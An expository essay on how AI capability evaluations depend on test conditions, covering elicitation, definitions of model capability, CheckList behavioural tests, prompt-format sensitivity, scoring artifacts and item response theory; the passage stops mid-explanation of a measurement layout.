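# Mapping the conditions under which an AI capability appears

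## What it means to say that a model can do something

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, developers and regulators use such tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies use them to find out whether it could automate particular tasks. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Most of the systems tested now are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. They can also write software or operate a computer when connected to the right tools. The results usually reach the public as an aggregate score, which is the average success over all the items.

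Suppose two models, A and B, take the same test of 200 office tasks. The testers provide tools (a web browser and a program for running code) for 100 of the tasks and no tools for the other 100. Both models score 50%. Model A succeeds about half the time on every task, with or without tools. Model B completes all 100 of the tasks that come with tools and none of the others.

Someone who oversees these models should treat them differently. Removing B's tools cuts its success rate from 100% to zero, so controlling access to tools is an excellent safeguard if the tasks are dangerous, but it has no effect on A. Repeated attempts do help A. If its failures are random, three independent attempts at a task give an 87.5% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5³), which is enough for a user who can recognise a right answer. Repeated attempts don't help B when it has no tools. B's 50% score also depends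 partly on how many tasks came with tools. If the testers had supplied them for 180 of the 200 tasks, B would have scored 90% and A still 50%.

### The conditions a test fixes

The conditions of a test are everything in it except the model and the question. Testers set all of the following conditions, whether or not they think about them.

| Condition | What the testers settle |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The wording of the instructions, any worked examples, the format of the answer |
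| Sampling | How much randomness goes into the choice of each word, how many attempts the model gets, and which attempt counts |
| Tools | A code interpreter, a command line, web search, or none of these |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps |
| Budget | How many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), how much time or how much money the model may use |
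| Feedback | Whether the model sees error messages or test results before it tries again |
| User | Who types the requests: an automatic script, a novice, an expert |
| Environment | The files, network and safeguards around the model, and the company that hosts it |

Some of these conditions are easy to overlook. Two companies hosting the same model may set different limits on the length of its input, or one may round the model's numbers more coarsely, so that its capabilities differ materially between them, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Results can also vary from run to run, even when testers set the randomness to zero.

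Testers who want to know how well a model can do a task must search among these conditions for the ones that bring out its best performance. This is called elicitation. (The International Network uses the word more broadly, for bringing out whatever level of performance an evaluation is about, which need not be the model's best.) *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools, choosing the best of several answers, adding a scaffold, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. An elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test obtained and what better elicitation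 would obtain from the same model. A single test result can't show the size of the gap, because nobody has yet observed the better performance.

### Harding and Sharadin's analysis

If results depend this much on the conditions, it is not obvious what "this model can do X" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin answer by drawing on a long philosophical debate about what it is for a person to be able to do something. They begin by breaking a test into its parts.

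An ability such as "adding two-digit numbers" is too loosely defined to test directly. A tester first has to choose queries, the occasions on which a model could show the ability, and a success condition for each. In this case, a query is a pair of numbers, such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum, 57. A template has to turn the pair into text that a language model can process, such as "What is 23 + 34?", and different templates would produce different texts from the same pair. Harding and Sharadin count the template among the background conditions, together with the sampling procedure and the rest of the set-up.

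The crudest test of whether a model can do something gives it one query under one set of background conditions and treats the result as decisive. A model can pass such a test by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. It will occasionally output 57 when that is the correct answer to an addition problem, but it cannot add. The model must therefore succeed reliably, over many queries. Poor conditions can also make a capable model fail. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He keeps that ability in a badly lit room, though he may well fail a test there. To correct for both problems, most people in machine learning, in Harding and Sharadin's view, use what they call the orthodox definition: a model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across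 the queries. If p(B) is the model's success rate under background conditions B, and r is the rate that counts as reliable, this means that p(B) ≥ r for at least one B.

This definition fails because a model can give the right answer by coincidence. Suppose a user tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. Or suppose the user tells it to reply to everything with a random number between 50 and 60, and 57 happens to come up. Both answers are right, but neither is evidence that the model can add. If a tester wrote the correct answer into every prompt, any model that can copy would count as able to do almost anything. Harding and Sharadin also give cases from real research. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with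 the premises. Its performance fell on items designed to make the shortcuts fail. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers wanted to use to test its causal reasoning.

Searching for the conditions under which a model does well can turn up high scores that are due to chance. A model that guesses at random on 20 yes/no questions has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right under any one prompt. If the guesses under different prompts are independent, a tester who tries 100 prompts has roughly a 45% chance of seeing at least one such score. The International Network therefore tells evaluators to choose their prompts and settings using one part of the test items and to take the final score from another part, which they have not looked at.

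Harding and Sharadin propose adding a condition to the orthodox definition. A model is able to do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, the model succeeds at X if its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. They call this "trying", but make no claim about an inner will. An output is directed at addition if the explanation "it was adding" predicts what the model would have produced in slightly different circumstances better than rival explanations do.

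One test of whether a model can do a task has two parts. The output should change when the tester changes something relevant to the task, and it should stay the same when the tester changes something irrelevant. For example, a model that is adding should answer 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" Its answer should change if the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not if the tester rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that a user has told to answer 57 to every question fails the first part, because it still answers 57 when the tester replaces 23 with 24. A model told to give random numbers will probably fail the second part, because it is likely to give a new number when the tester replaces "+" with "plus".

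The first part of the test requires only that the answer change, not that the new answer be correct, because a model can try to add and get the sum wrong. But a model that always returned the true sum plus one would pass both parts, and from the test alone we would conclude that it was trying to add and failing.

The full evaluation protocol runs as follows:

1. Choose a way to operationalise the ability, and generate many queries.
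2. Choose several different sets of background conditions.
3. Run every query under each set.
4. Apply a test fixed in advance, such as the two-part one, to every output, and throw away the outputs that were not attempts at the task.
5. Check whether there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on what remains. If there is, it has the ability. If there is none, it lacks it.

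Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 requests and gets 38 of the other 40 right. An ordinary benchmark would score it at 38%, while the protocol drops the refusals and gives 95%. It is useful to separate how often a model tries from how often it succeeds when it tries, because different interventions affect the two rates. Harding and Sharadin suggest that training a model on human ratings of its answers, the common way of making it refuse harmful requests, mostly lowers the first rate and leaves the second about the same. Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning mostly affect the second. Both rates matter to an overseer, and Harding and Sharadin recommend measuring how often a model tries when the question is what it will do in practice.

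They acknowledge that the test has limits. The 95% is weak evidence if the model attempted only a narrow range of queries, since the 40 may have been the easy ones. For some abilities, such as translation, nearly any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost nothing to use for the second part of the test. Researchers may also never be able to tell from behaviour alone which explanation of an output is best, so they may have to look at the computations inside the model.

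### Competence and performance

Kevin in the dark room illustrates a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, which is a capacity, and performance, which is what someone does with that capacity on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction without reference to human knowledge, so that it can apply to machines. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

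Someone can perform well without being competent, like a student who cheats, or be competent and perform badly, like a student who panics. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models usually consider only the first possibility, so they look for ways to explain success away but take failure at face value. A textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), covers both, stating that passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not prove its absence.

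Three of Millière and Rathkopf's examples show how ordinary the misleading failures are. Hu and Frank found that models did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to sentences such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". Answering the question required the additional skill of making explicit judgments about grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on verb agreement in deeply nested sentences, but Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. In the third example, only the amount of computation varied. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat its internal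 processing before it answers, and gave it a sentence about mini lamps made from glow sticks in mason jars, where someone "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

It is not always clear what belongs to the ability and what to the conditions. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or surpassed people on puzzles involving analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models of the time did badly without a code interpreter. Whether counting is part of analogical reasoning is partly a question of definition, which more data cannot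 settle. But readers with either definition could use results for both alphabets, each with and without the interpreter, whereas a statement that the models can or cannot reason by analogy is useful only to readers who share the definition behind it.

Some linguists reject the distinction between competence and performance for machines. People can work out a deeply nested sentence if they have more time or a pencil, which is a large part of the reason for separating their competence from their performance. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that nothing suggests a language model would handle such sentences differently with more time or working memory. This looks hard to maintain as a general claim about language models, since models that reason at length do much better at mathematics when they can write more before answering. Those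 results don't refute the narrower claim about nested sentences, however. The paper is about whether language models are good theories of human language, which a tester doesn't need to settle. A tester only needs "competence" to mean what Millière and Rathkopf mean by it, the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, which raises the question of what those conditions are.

### What an existence claim leaves out

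Harding and Sharadin's definition repairs the orthodox one but keeps its form. It still begins "there is some set of background conditions", which makes it an existence claim. Add to A and B a third model, C, that completes every task with or without tools, and let 90% count as reliable. (Assume that every output is a real attempt, so that the two definitions agree.)

| Model | Success without tools | Success with tools | Average | Some condition with at least 90%? |
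|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | No |
| B | 0% | 100% | 50% | Yes |
| C | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |

The average does not distinguish A from B. The existence claim does, but it does not distinguish B from C. Only the two columns of success rates distinguish all three, and those columns are a very small map of conditions. In the earlier notation, the map is the whole function p(B), and the existence claim is a single fact about its highest point.

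The existence claim leaves out which condition produced the success, and for B that was the most useful thing to know. It also leaves out how many conditions would have worked, so a model that succeeds under one prompt in a thousand gets the same verdict as one that succeeds under nearly all of them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a much stricter standard, counting a capability as present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. By that standard the one-in-a-thousand model lacks the capability, though the same paper uses "latent" for capabilities that the right prompt can bring out, to distinguish them from absent ones that would take new training.

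Other recent definitions come closer to mapping the conditions under which a capability appears. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share the same conditions, so neither a benchmark's name nor a single failed item counts as a finding about capability. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), on models that handle images as well as text, gives three success rates for one model on one task. The first is for the task as it stands, the second is for when testers supply correct answers to the earlier steps it depends on, and the third is for when they supply false ones. For example, if the task were to compare two bars in a chart, an earlier step might be to read their heights. A model with a low first rate and a high second one can compare the heights well but reads them badly.

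The other omission is how much effort and computation it takes to bring out a capability. Some capabilities appear in response to a plain request, while others require weeks of work on prompts by a specialist and a large computing bill. Harding and Sharadin mention in a footnote that one way to measure this is by how much computation it takes to bring out the capability through fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the task.

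For the worst kinds of misuse, however, the right question may be whether any prompt works at all. If a single prompt gets a model to give usable instructions for making a pathogen, and that prompt spreads, it doesn't matter that 999 others failed. Harding and Sharadin allow that for some harmful capabilities a single success in any situation may be cause for concern, which amounts to setting r close to zero. The International Network likewise suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk and averages to describe typical use, and the AI Security Institute wants testers to look for dangerous capabilities at the upper limit of what a model can do.

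The reply is right about where to search, but that is no reason for testers to discard the record of the search. The AI Security Institute itself uses elicitation to work out which attackers could obtain a given performance, since attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing they can pay for. A capability that any amateur could elicit calls for different precautions from one that only a well-funded team could reach, even if the highest score is the same. It is even harder to establish that a model fails under all conditions, because that claim covers conditions nobody has tried. A failed search therefore limits the risk only on some assumption about how good the search was.

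### Where the model ends

Separating a model from the conditions of a test requires knowing where the model ends and the conditions begin. The core of a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. Because the function works with tokens and scores rather than ordinary text, a tokenizer has to cut the text into tokens first, and a sampling procedure has to turn the scores into words afterwards. Commercial products add hidden instructions, input and output filters, and connections to other software.

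Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function alone and treat everything else, including the tokenizer, as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely a matter of convention and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. On their view, very elaborate scaffolding or fine-tuning makes a new model, although a model that needs only a little fine-tuning to succeed probably had the ability before. Carro and colleagues' framework includes a reporting scheme with the same division, which separates a system's "identity conditions" (architecture, version, and whether it has been fine-tuned) from its "operational context" (type of access, settings, tools, budget, and hardware).

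For an overseer, what counts as part of the system depends on what users can change. Suppose a filter catches every harmful answer before a user sees it. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability as deployed. This is reassuring as long as the company runs the model on its own computers and keeps the filter on. It offers little reassurance if the company publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then run the core function without the filter. Evaluators can safely include conditions that users cannot alter in the description of the system, but they should vary the others during testing.

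Comparisons between models run into the same difficulty, because the same prompt may suit one model and handicap another. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, provided that its outputs there are real attempts. The International Network wants all models to be marked the same way in every case, but thinks that whether they should also get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. For example, a buyer who will use one standard prompt for everything has good reason to test every model with that prompt.

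### The 2023 proposal in *Science*

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made an early case against relying on a single score in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in April 2023. They argued that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in any particular situation. Their main example was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown by Buolamwini and Gebru had shown that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The same program would have scored far better if it had been tested only on light-skinned faces. Burnell and colleagues also described a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found.

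Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers break results down by the features of the problem that affect performance, and explain how they combined the results. Benchmarks should vary those features systematically. Researchers should also publish the result for every test item, along with information about each item, so that other people can do analyses the original team did not think of. This was rare at the time. Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. They also acknowledged drawbacks. Labelling the features of thousands of items takes a lot of work, and anyone who divides a data set into enough small pieces will find differences that are only noise.

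Melanie Mitchell, one of the sixteen, called the proposal just a start in an article from the Santa Fe Institute, because so much AI development happens in companies, where academic publishing norms have little influence. A later paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, repeats the demand for item-level results and presents OpenEval, an archive of ten million model responses to 155,000 benchmark items, as evidence that releasing them is feasible.

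The recommendations mostly cover differences between test items, such as skin type in the face example, and barely address tools, scaffolds and budgets. If the testers had run model B on all 200 office tasks without tools and published every result, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, readers would have seen 200 well-documented failures and had no reason to suspect that the model would succeed at those tasks with a web browser and a code interpreter.

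## CheckList and the effect of rewording a test

Publishing the result for every test item, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, helps only if the test contains items on which a system would behave differently. A test of product reviews in which nobody writes "not bad" can't reveal that a system classifies the phrase as a complaint. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a systematic way of writing such items. It is a good example of a behavioural test suite, a set of tests that check only a system's output for a given input, not how the system works inside. The systems tested are long out of date, so the failure rates below are only of historical interest, but the design can be used for current language models with few changes.

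### The CheckList grid

CheckList arranges tests in a grid, with linguistic capabilities as rows and three types of test as columns. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities to start with, including vocabulary, negation, the order of events, the names of people and places, and robustness to typos. A minimum functionality test is a set of short, easy examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change to the input that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should matter and checks that the output doesn't move the wrong way.

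The table gives one example of each for sentiment analysis, the task of labelling a text as positive, negative or neutral. The last column shows the failure rate of the system Google sold at the time.

| Test type | Capability | Example item | The system passes if | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Negation | "I didn't love the food." | It answers "negative" | 76.4% |
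| Invariance | Names | In a tweet asking an airline to fly to Cuba, replace "Cuba" with "Canada" | Its answer stays the same | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Vocabulary | Add "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline | Its answer does not become more positive | 34.6% |

Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same system, so nobody has to know the right answer to either input. Ribeiro and colleagues could therefore run them on unlabelled tweets. (Harding and Sharadin's test for coincidental success uses the same two kinds of change.) Minimum functionality tests do need right answers, and writing hundreds of these tests by hand is slow, so CheckList generates them from templates. The first example in the table comes from the template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]". With 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 nouns, this template produces 1,000 sentences,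 and the testers have to label it only once, as "negative".

### What the tests found in 2019 and 2020

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment systems that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, along with two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. On a standard benchmark of film reviews, BERT had scored 92.7% and RoBERTa 94.8%. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
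|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Add a random web address or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add a positive phrase | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

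BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained negation. Most of those sentences presumably held other clues to the reviewer's opinion, which the templates leave out. Some of the failures, however, are due as much to the test as to the system. BERT misclassified 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels.

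The pattern was similar in two other tasks. BERT and RoBERTa had exceeded human accuracy on a benchmark for judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Yet RoBERTa failed every item that paired a question like "How can I become more optimistic?" with "How can I become less pessimistic?", and BERT treated questions about eating before 10pm and after 10pm as duplicates 98% of the time. A larger version of BERT had done well on a reading comprehension benchmark, but it failed every item with "not" in the question, such as "Who is not an actor?"

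Two user studies examined whether other people could find faults this way. In the first, the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment system spent about five hours with CheckList. The team already had its own benchmarks for negation and had fixed many faults that customers had reported. It came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and discovered many faults it hadn't known about. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the team would have found in five hours without CheckList.

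In the second study, eighteen people who had experience with language software got two hours to write minimum functionality tests for BERT on the Quora task. Six worked unaided, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the templates.

| Average per person | Unaided | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
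| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities covered | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Faults worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in faults found came from the list, a set of short descriptions. Adding templates produced more examples and raised the average from 5.5 to 6.2 faults, but with six people in a group that difference could easily be chance. Participants rated the seriousness of the faults they found themselves, though someone who had written none of the tests later gave almost the same totals.

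### Changing only the format of a prompt

BERT took a sentence and returned a label. A general-purpose language model also takes instructions, and usually some worked examples, so a tester makes many more choices that shouldn't affect the result. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) ran what amounts to a very large invariance test on these choices, changing each prompt's formatting but not its words.

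They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates formats by varying capitalization, the punctuation after a label, the spacing between parts, and the numbering style. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" might become "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". They then drew 10 random formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest they highlight was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In one task, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

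Ten formats are a small sample, and trying more can only widen the spread, but testing 320 formats on 2,500 items would take 800,000 evaluations. The paper's algorithm, FormatSpread, needs fewer. It tries formats on small batches of items, runs more evaluations on those that look most likely to be the best, and then repeats the search for the worst. With 40,000 evaluations, 5% of the total, it came within 2 points of the true spread. In a search over 320 formats, the larger LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. A reported range is hard to interpret unless the testers say how many formats they tried.

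The choice of format could also change which model looked better. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points under a different format. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant, so a researcher who tried only one of the formats could have wrongly concluded that the leading model was better in general.

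Sclar and colleagues also took sequences of three formats, each differing from the previous one by a single small edit, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily across the sequence. It did so about a third of the time, as often as three numbers in random order would. This makes it hard to map performance from a few tested formats, because one can't infer much about an untested format from the results on either side of it.

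### How much of this is the marking?

A model can also lose marks for a correct answer that the scoring program fails to recognise. Results from Sclar and colleagues suggest this. They scored some results by whether the start of the output matched the expected answer, and others by which of the permitted answers the model assigned the highest probability. Accuracy changed by at least 5 points for 24% of single edits to the format under the first rule, compared with 11% under the second.

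Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring of both kinds. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompt templates, and compared the older scoring methods with a separate language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge was used. Rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, and the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 would mean the same order every time). On a mathematics benchmark, where the ordinary scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the rankings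 were already stable without the judge.

A later experiment isolates the effect of scoring more cleanly. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering ARC-Challenge questions, but marked only the first character of each output. Average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, because the outputs began with words like "Let" or "Looking" instead of a letter from A to D. When they searched the same outputs for the final answer, accuracy was 75.5%, so nearly all of the drop came from the marking method.

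I find this convincing as an explanation of many of the largest swings, at least on multiple-choice tests, but it doesn't explain everything. Some of the best evidence against the broader claim comes from Hua and colleagues' own check of their judge. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was right under some templates and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Average accuracy can stay steady despite this, because the questions a model gains under a new wording offset the ones it loses. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports the same pattern for four systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on average accuracy but changed between 8% and 23% of the answers,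 which is a serious fault for a pathologist.

*JudgeSense* (2026) objects that someone also has to choose the wording of the judge's prompt, and argues that testers should measure the judge's sensitivity to that wording instead of assuming that it is harmless. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests language models as judges of how other models use tools, minor changes to the judge's instructions moved its agreement with the correct verdicts by 1 to 5 points. That is small compared with the swings that rigid scoring can cause, but as large as many of the differences between leading models.

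Tasks that need no answer matching avoid the dispute. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for answers of an exact length. "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 49.5% of the time, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" only 28.9%. The scorer can't explain this gap, because a program counted the words. Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain it either, since a positive sentence that mentioned the number later also did badly in a follow-up with nine of the models. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and 24% of the pairs of models with a clear order swapped places. The task is narrow, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off, so a model that can draft and count before it answers might do better.

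### How sensitive current models are

Newer models are less sensitive to some changes than to others. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by at most 0.4 points on average, but the most damaging word-level change, such as typing errors or odd spacing, lowered it by 6.5. The corresponding drops for GPT-5, set to do very little reasoning, were 5.7 and 9.3 points. In a separate test with typing errors and similar noise, letting Claude reason before it answered reduced the average loss only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

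Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that changing the prompt had almost no effect on scores. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three very different prompts, with their normal reasoning on, and their scores were equivalent to within 2 points. Both models scored about 98% or more with every prompt, so a better prompt could hardly have raised their scores, though a bad one could still have lowered them.

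A standard prompt can give misleading results even with a recent model. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks, while two Claude models scored above 87% on all five with the same prompts. On a task where about half the answers should have been "yes", GPT-5.4 answered "yes" 98.7% of the time when the prompt included worked examples, and 45.5% of the time with a simpler prompt. Testing with only the first prompt would have badly underestimated the model. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel a model's writing is, includes even newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored above GPT-6 Astra under the original prompt and below it under two of five rewordings, though with only ten responses per rewording, the order could have changed by chance.

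It is also easy to change the task by accident while trying to change only the wording. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of wording and missing information separately for AI systems that repair and extend software. It rewrote the requests in 381 tasks from standard benchmarks to resemble those of real users, which are more casual and leave out more information. Seven models solved 6.4 percentage points fewer tasks on average after the rewrite. The casual style alone had small effects that varied by model. The missing information mattered more, and for repairs, a statement of what the software should do made a difference of about 8 points. An invariance test should keep that statement in every version, but a test of how the system will serve real users should often leave it out.

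### One capability under five wordings

Suppose a model has to find the payment deadline in each of 100 contracts, and the testers word the request in five different ways.

| Wording | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| "What is the payment deadline?" | 92 |
| "State the date by which payment is due." | 90 |
| "By when must the buyer pay?" | 88 |
| "Payment deadline:" | 90 |
| "Give no date other than the payment deadline." | 70 |

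The mean is 86%, the range is 70% to 92%, and the worst case is 70%. With 100 contracts, a score near 90% has a standard error of 3 points, so the first four wordings are indistinguishable. The fifth is clearly worse, and the table is more useful than these summaries because it shows which wording to avoid. A company that writes all the prompts itself can avoid that wording, but one whose customers write their own should plan for a score nearer 70%.

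"Worst case" can also mean the share of contracts that the model gets right under all five wordings. Calculating that share requires the results for each contract, which the table doesn't give. The model made 70 errors in total (8 + 10 + 12 + 10 + 30). If each error was on a different contract, the model got only 30 contracts right under all five wordings. If the errors under the first four wordings were all on contracts that it also got wrong under the fifth, it got 70 right.

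This stricter figure falls as testers add wordings, so it can look alarming. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on school mathematics problems, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem across their benchmarks. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original problems but got only 38.2% right under every wording. A model with an independent 5% chance of error on each wording would get 36% of problems right under all 20 (0.95²⁰), so Phi-4 could still be quite reliable on any single wording. Some of the rewordings may also have been faulty. Only other language models, not people, checked that they kept the same answer. The kind of rewording that lowered scores most turned a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the example the paper prints, the original problem stated how much thinner one book was than another, but the reworded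 version asked for that difference, and Phi-4 replied that it had too little information.

### The cells nobody filled

Testers choose the rows of a grid, the kinds of change and the templates, and they can only choose what they think of. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a long list of tests for one system but did not think of hashtags such as "#IHateYou", which the Microsoft team later tested on the same system. Even a filled cell covers less than its label suggests. On the Quora task, RoBERTa made no errors on a test of time order that asked it to distinguish someone's life before taking a job from their life after it, but it failed 96.8% of the items that asked it to distinguish "is" from "used to be".

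Passing a test shows only that the testers found no failures in the examples they used. If a system passes all 200 examples from one template, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that template is below about 1.5%, but this bound doesn't apply to other templates. The three commercial sentiment systems all correctly labelled sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues noted that this did not make the systems fair.

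Some evidence suggests that a grid is informative beyond its own cells. In *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) trained BERT from 100 different random starting points, producing 100 models with similar accuracy on reviews of home and kitchen products. The models' results on eight capabilities, such as negation and comparison, helped to predict their accuracy on five of ten other kinds of review. One of the two negation cells included every review containing "not" or "n't", which was just over half of the data, so a score on it was little more specific than the overall average.

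A grid also doesn't rank its cells by difficulty. It can show that a system handles "not poor" and fails on "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", but it doesn't measure how much harder the second sentence is. A tester would need that measure, which ability scales are meant to provide, to predict the result on a sentence nobody has tried.

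## Predicting success from task demands: ADeLe and time horizons

People who design exams have long needed a measure of how hard each question is, and many of them get it from item response theory. This is a family of statistical models that start from a table of who answered which question correctly. They estimate an ability for every test-taker and a difficulty for every question. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

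P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance rises to 73% if ability exceeds difficulty by 1 and to 88% if it exceeds it by 2, and falls to 27% if ability is 1 below difficulty.

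These numbers have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged, so statisticians fix the zero by convention, often at the average ability of the group. The same language model might score +1 in a comparison with older models and −1 in a comparison with newer ones. The ranking of questions by difficulty can also depend on the group. Long multiplications may be harder than trivia for models without a code interpreter but easier for models with one.

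In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) regard this dependence on the group as a particular problem for AI, because new systems keep joining it. A question also has no estimated difficulty until some systems have tried it, so the basic theory can't predict the result on a new question. Burden and colleagues avoid both problems by using a task's own features to work out what it demands.

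### Sight and navigation in the Animal-AI Olympics

Their method uses a "measurement layout", a diagram that connects a task's features to a system's abilities through explicit formulas. They tried it on the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents had to find and reach a reward in a simulated three-dimensional arena. They chose 69 of the simpler tasks and 68 of the agents entered, without knowing anything about how those agents worked.

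Four features describe each task: the size of the reward, its distance, whether it is to the left or right, and whether it is behind the agent. Four numbers also describe each agent. These are its navigation ability, its visual ability, any preference for turning left or right, and a noise level for whatever the other three don't explain. The layout predicts success in these steps:

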